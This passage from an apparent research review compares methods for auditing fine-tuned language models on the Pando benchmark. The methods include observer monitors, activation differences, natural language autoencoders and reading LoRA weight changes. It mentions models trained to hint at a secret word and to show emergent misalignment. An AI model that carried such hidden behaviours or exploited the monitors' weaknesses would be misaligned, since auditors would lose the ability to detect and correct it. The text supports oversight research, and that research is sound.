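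The observer's lead of 0.079 over the outside model is one of the best results for any method with access to internals. The two models in the last rows are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and had the same training data, so the data alone doesn't explain the lead. But both did much worse than an outside model without this training, so they may be poor monitors, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of shared weights.

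The observer's lead also depends on how the methods answer. When they reasoned before stating a probability, the observer's AUROC was 0.823, roughly the same as that of GLM-5.3, an outside monitor. Part of the drop comes from the change in format, because the higher scores use answer-token probabilities rather than a stated percentage. Still, an auditor who can have a strong outside model reason about the transcript may gain little from the observer.

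Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change the models' own behaviour, using the measured outcomes of earlier edits. The trained models did considerably better than untrained ones on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source and on questions with planted hints. Labelled examples therefore helped with this task, whereas the researchers had found that tools that read hidden states did not. They don't claim that the models gained access to their own internals, and some of the improvement may come from learning which kinds of edits usually matter.

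Self-explanation training combines more data with a new way of reading hidden states, and no study has fully separated the effects of the two. Training on thousands of decisions by the model under study would also exceed the ten-decision limit in *Pando*. A fair test would train on other models with known rules, then use only ten decisions by the model under study.

### Comparing a model with its original

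When an auditor has both a fine-tuned model and its original, they can run the same text through both and subtract the hidden states:

d(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

Both models encode the BMW's colour, so the subtraction should remove much of what they share. This addresses the main weakness of the logit lens and SAE features in *Pando*, which was that their scores mostly reflected the input and hardly depended on the rule.

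*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe such differences. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models trained to hint at one. The researchers also tried to use NLAs to detect *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples starts to misbehave more broadly. The NLAs did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

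Activation differences are a new way to read hidden states, but they require the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. It is hard to predict whether they would help in *Pando*. The difference might mainly reflect that the model has learned to judge cars, which the observer already knows. At the last layer, it may reflect little more than how far fine-tuning has moved the model towards yes or no on that car. The useful test would be whether the difference at the colour token is larger when the rule uses colour.

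### Reading the weights

All the methods so far depend on which inputs the observer has seen, whereas the weights are the same for every input. In *Pando*, fine-tuning changed each query and value matrix W in the attention heads to

W′ = W + 2BA

where B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. Across Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, these small matrices contain about 1.6 million numbers, less than a thousandth of the model. Together with the original weights, they determine the decision on every possible car, including those at end points that the ten known cars never reach.

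The weights therefore contain everything an observer could need, but the query budget does not allow running the model on the new car, so the observer would have to read the rule from the weights directly. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to split a model's weights into simpler components, only a few of which the model needs on any one input. If one component handled drivetrain and another horsepower, the observer could list the relevant fields even if the scores from the known cars were misleading.

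Of these candidates, weights are the clearest case of a new source, but also the least tested. The closest attempt is a method from the *AuditBench* follow-up, which isolates the dominant direction in the weight changes to find hidden behaviours, not to predict decisions on new inputs. Nobody seems to have compared weight-based signals with a black-box baseline on held-out decisions.

### What would show that a new source is needed

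The 720 *Pando* models could support a much stronger test than the automated search. Researchers could train a reader on the hidden states and RelP scores of several hundred models with known rules, then test it on new models, given ten known decisions from each. A second reader would get the same training without the hidden states or scores, to measure how much of the first reader's performance comes from learning what such rules usually look like. Both readers would choose their own inputs in one version of the test and receive random inputs in the other.

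If the first reader kept improving as it trained on more models, the old sources would still contain unused information, and the search would have stalled because ten decisions and a general-purpose language model were not enough to extract it. If the reader stopped improving well below the limit, and adding the weight changes then raised its accuracy on the same inputs, that would be good evidence that a new source was needed. The gain should disappear if the reader is given another model's weight changes instead.

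Rules with four fields and ten random cars would give the clearest result. An observer who knows every field and threshold can reach only about 79 per cent there, so a higher score would mean that the signal reveals decisions at end points that none of the known cars reached. If a reader of weights beat 79 per cent and a well-trained reader of hidden states and gradients didn't, the difference would be hard to attribute to better engineering.
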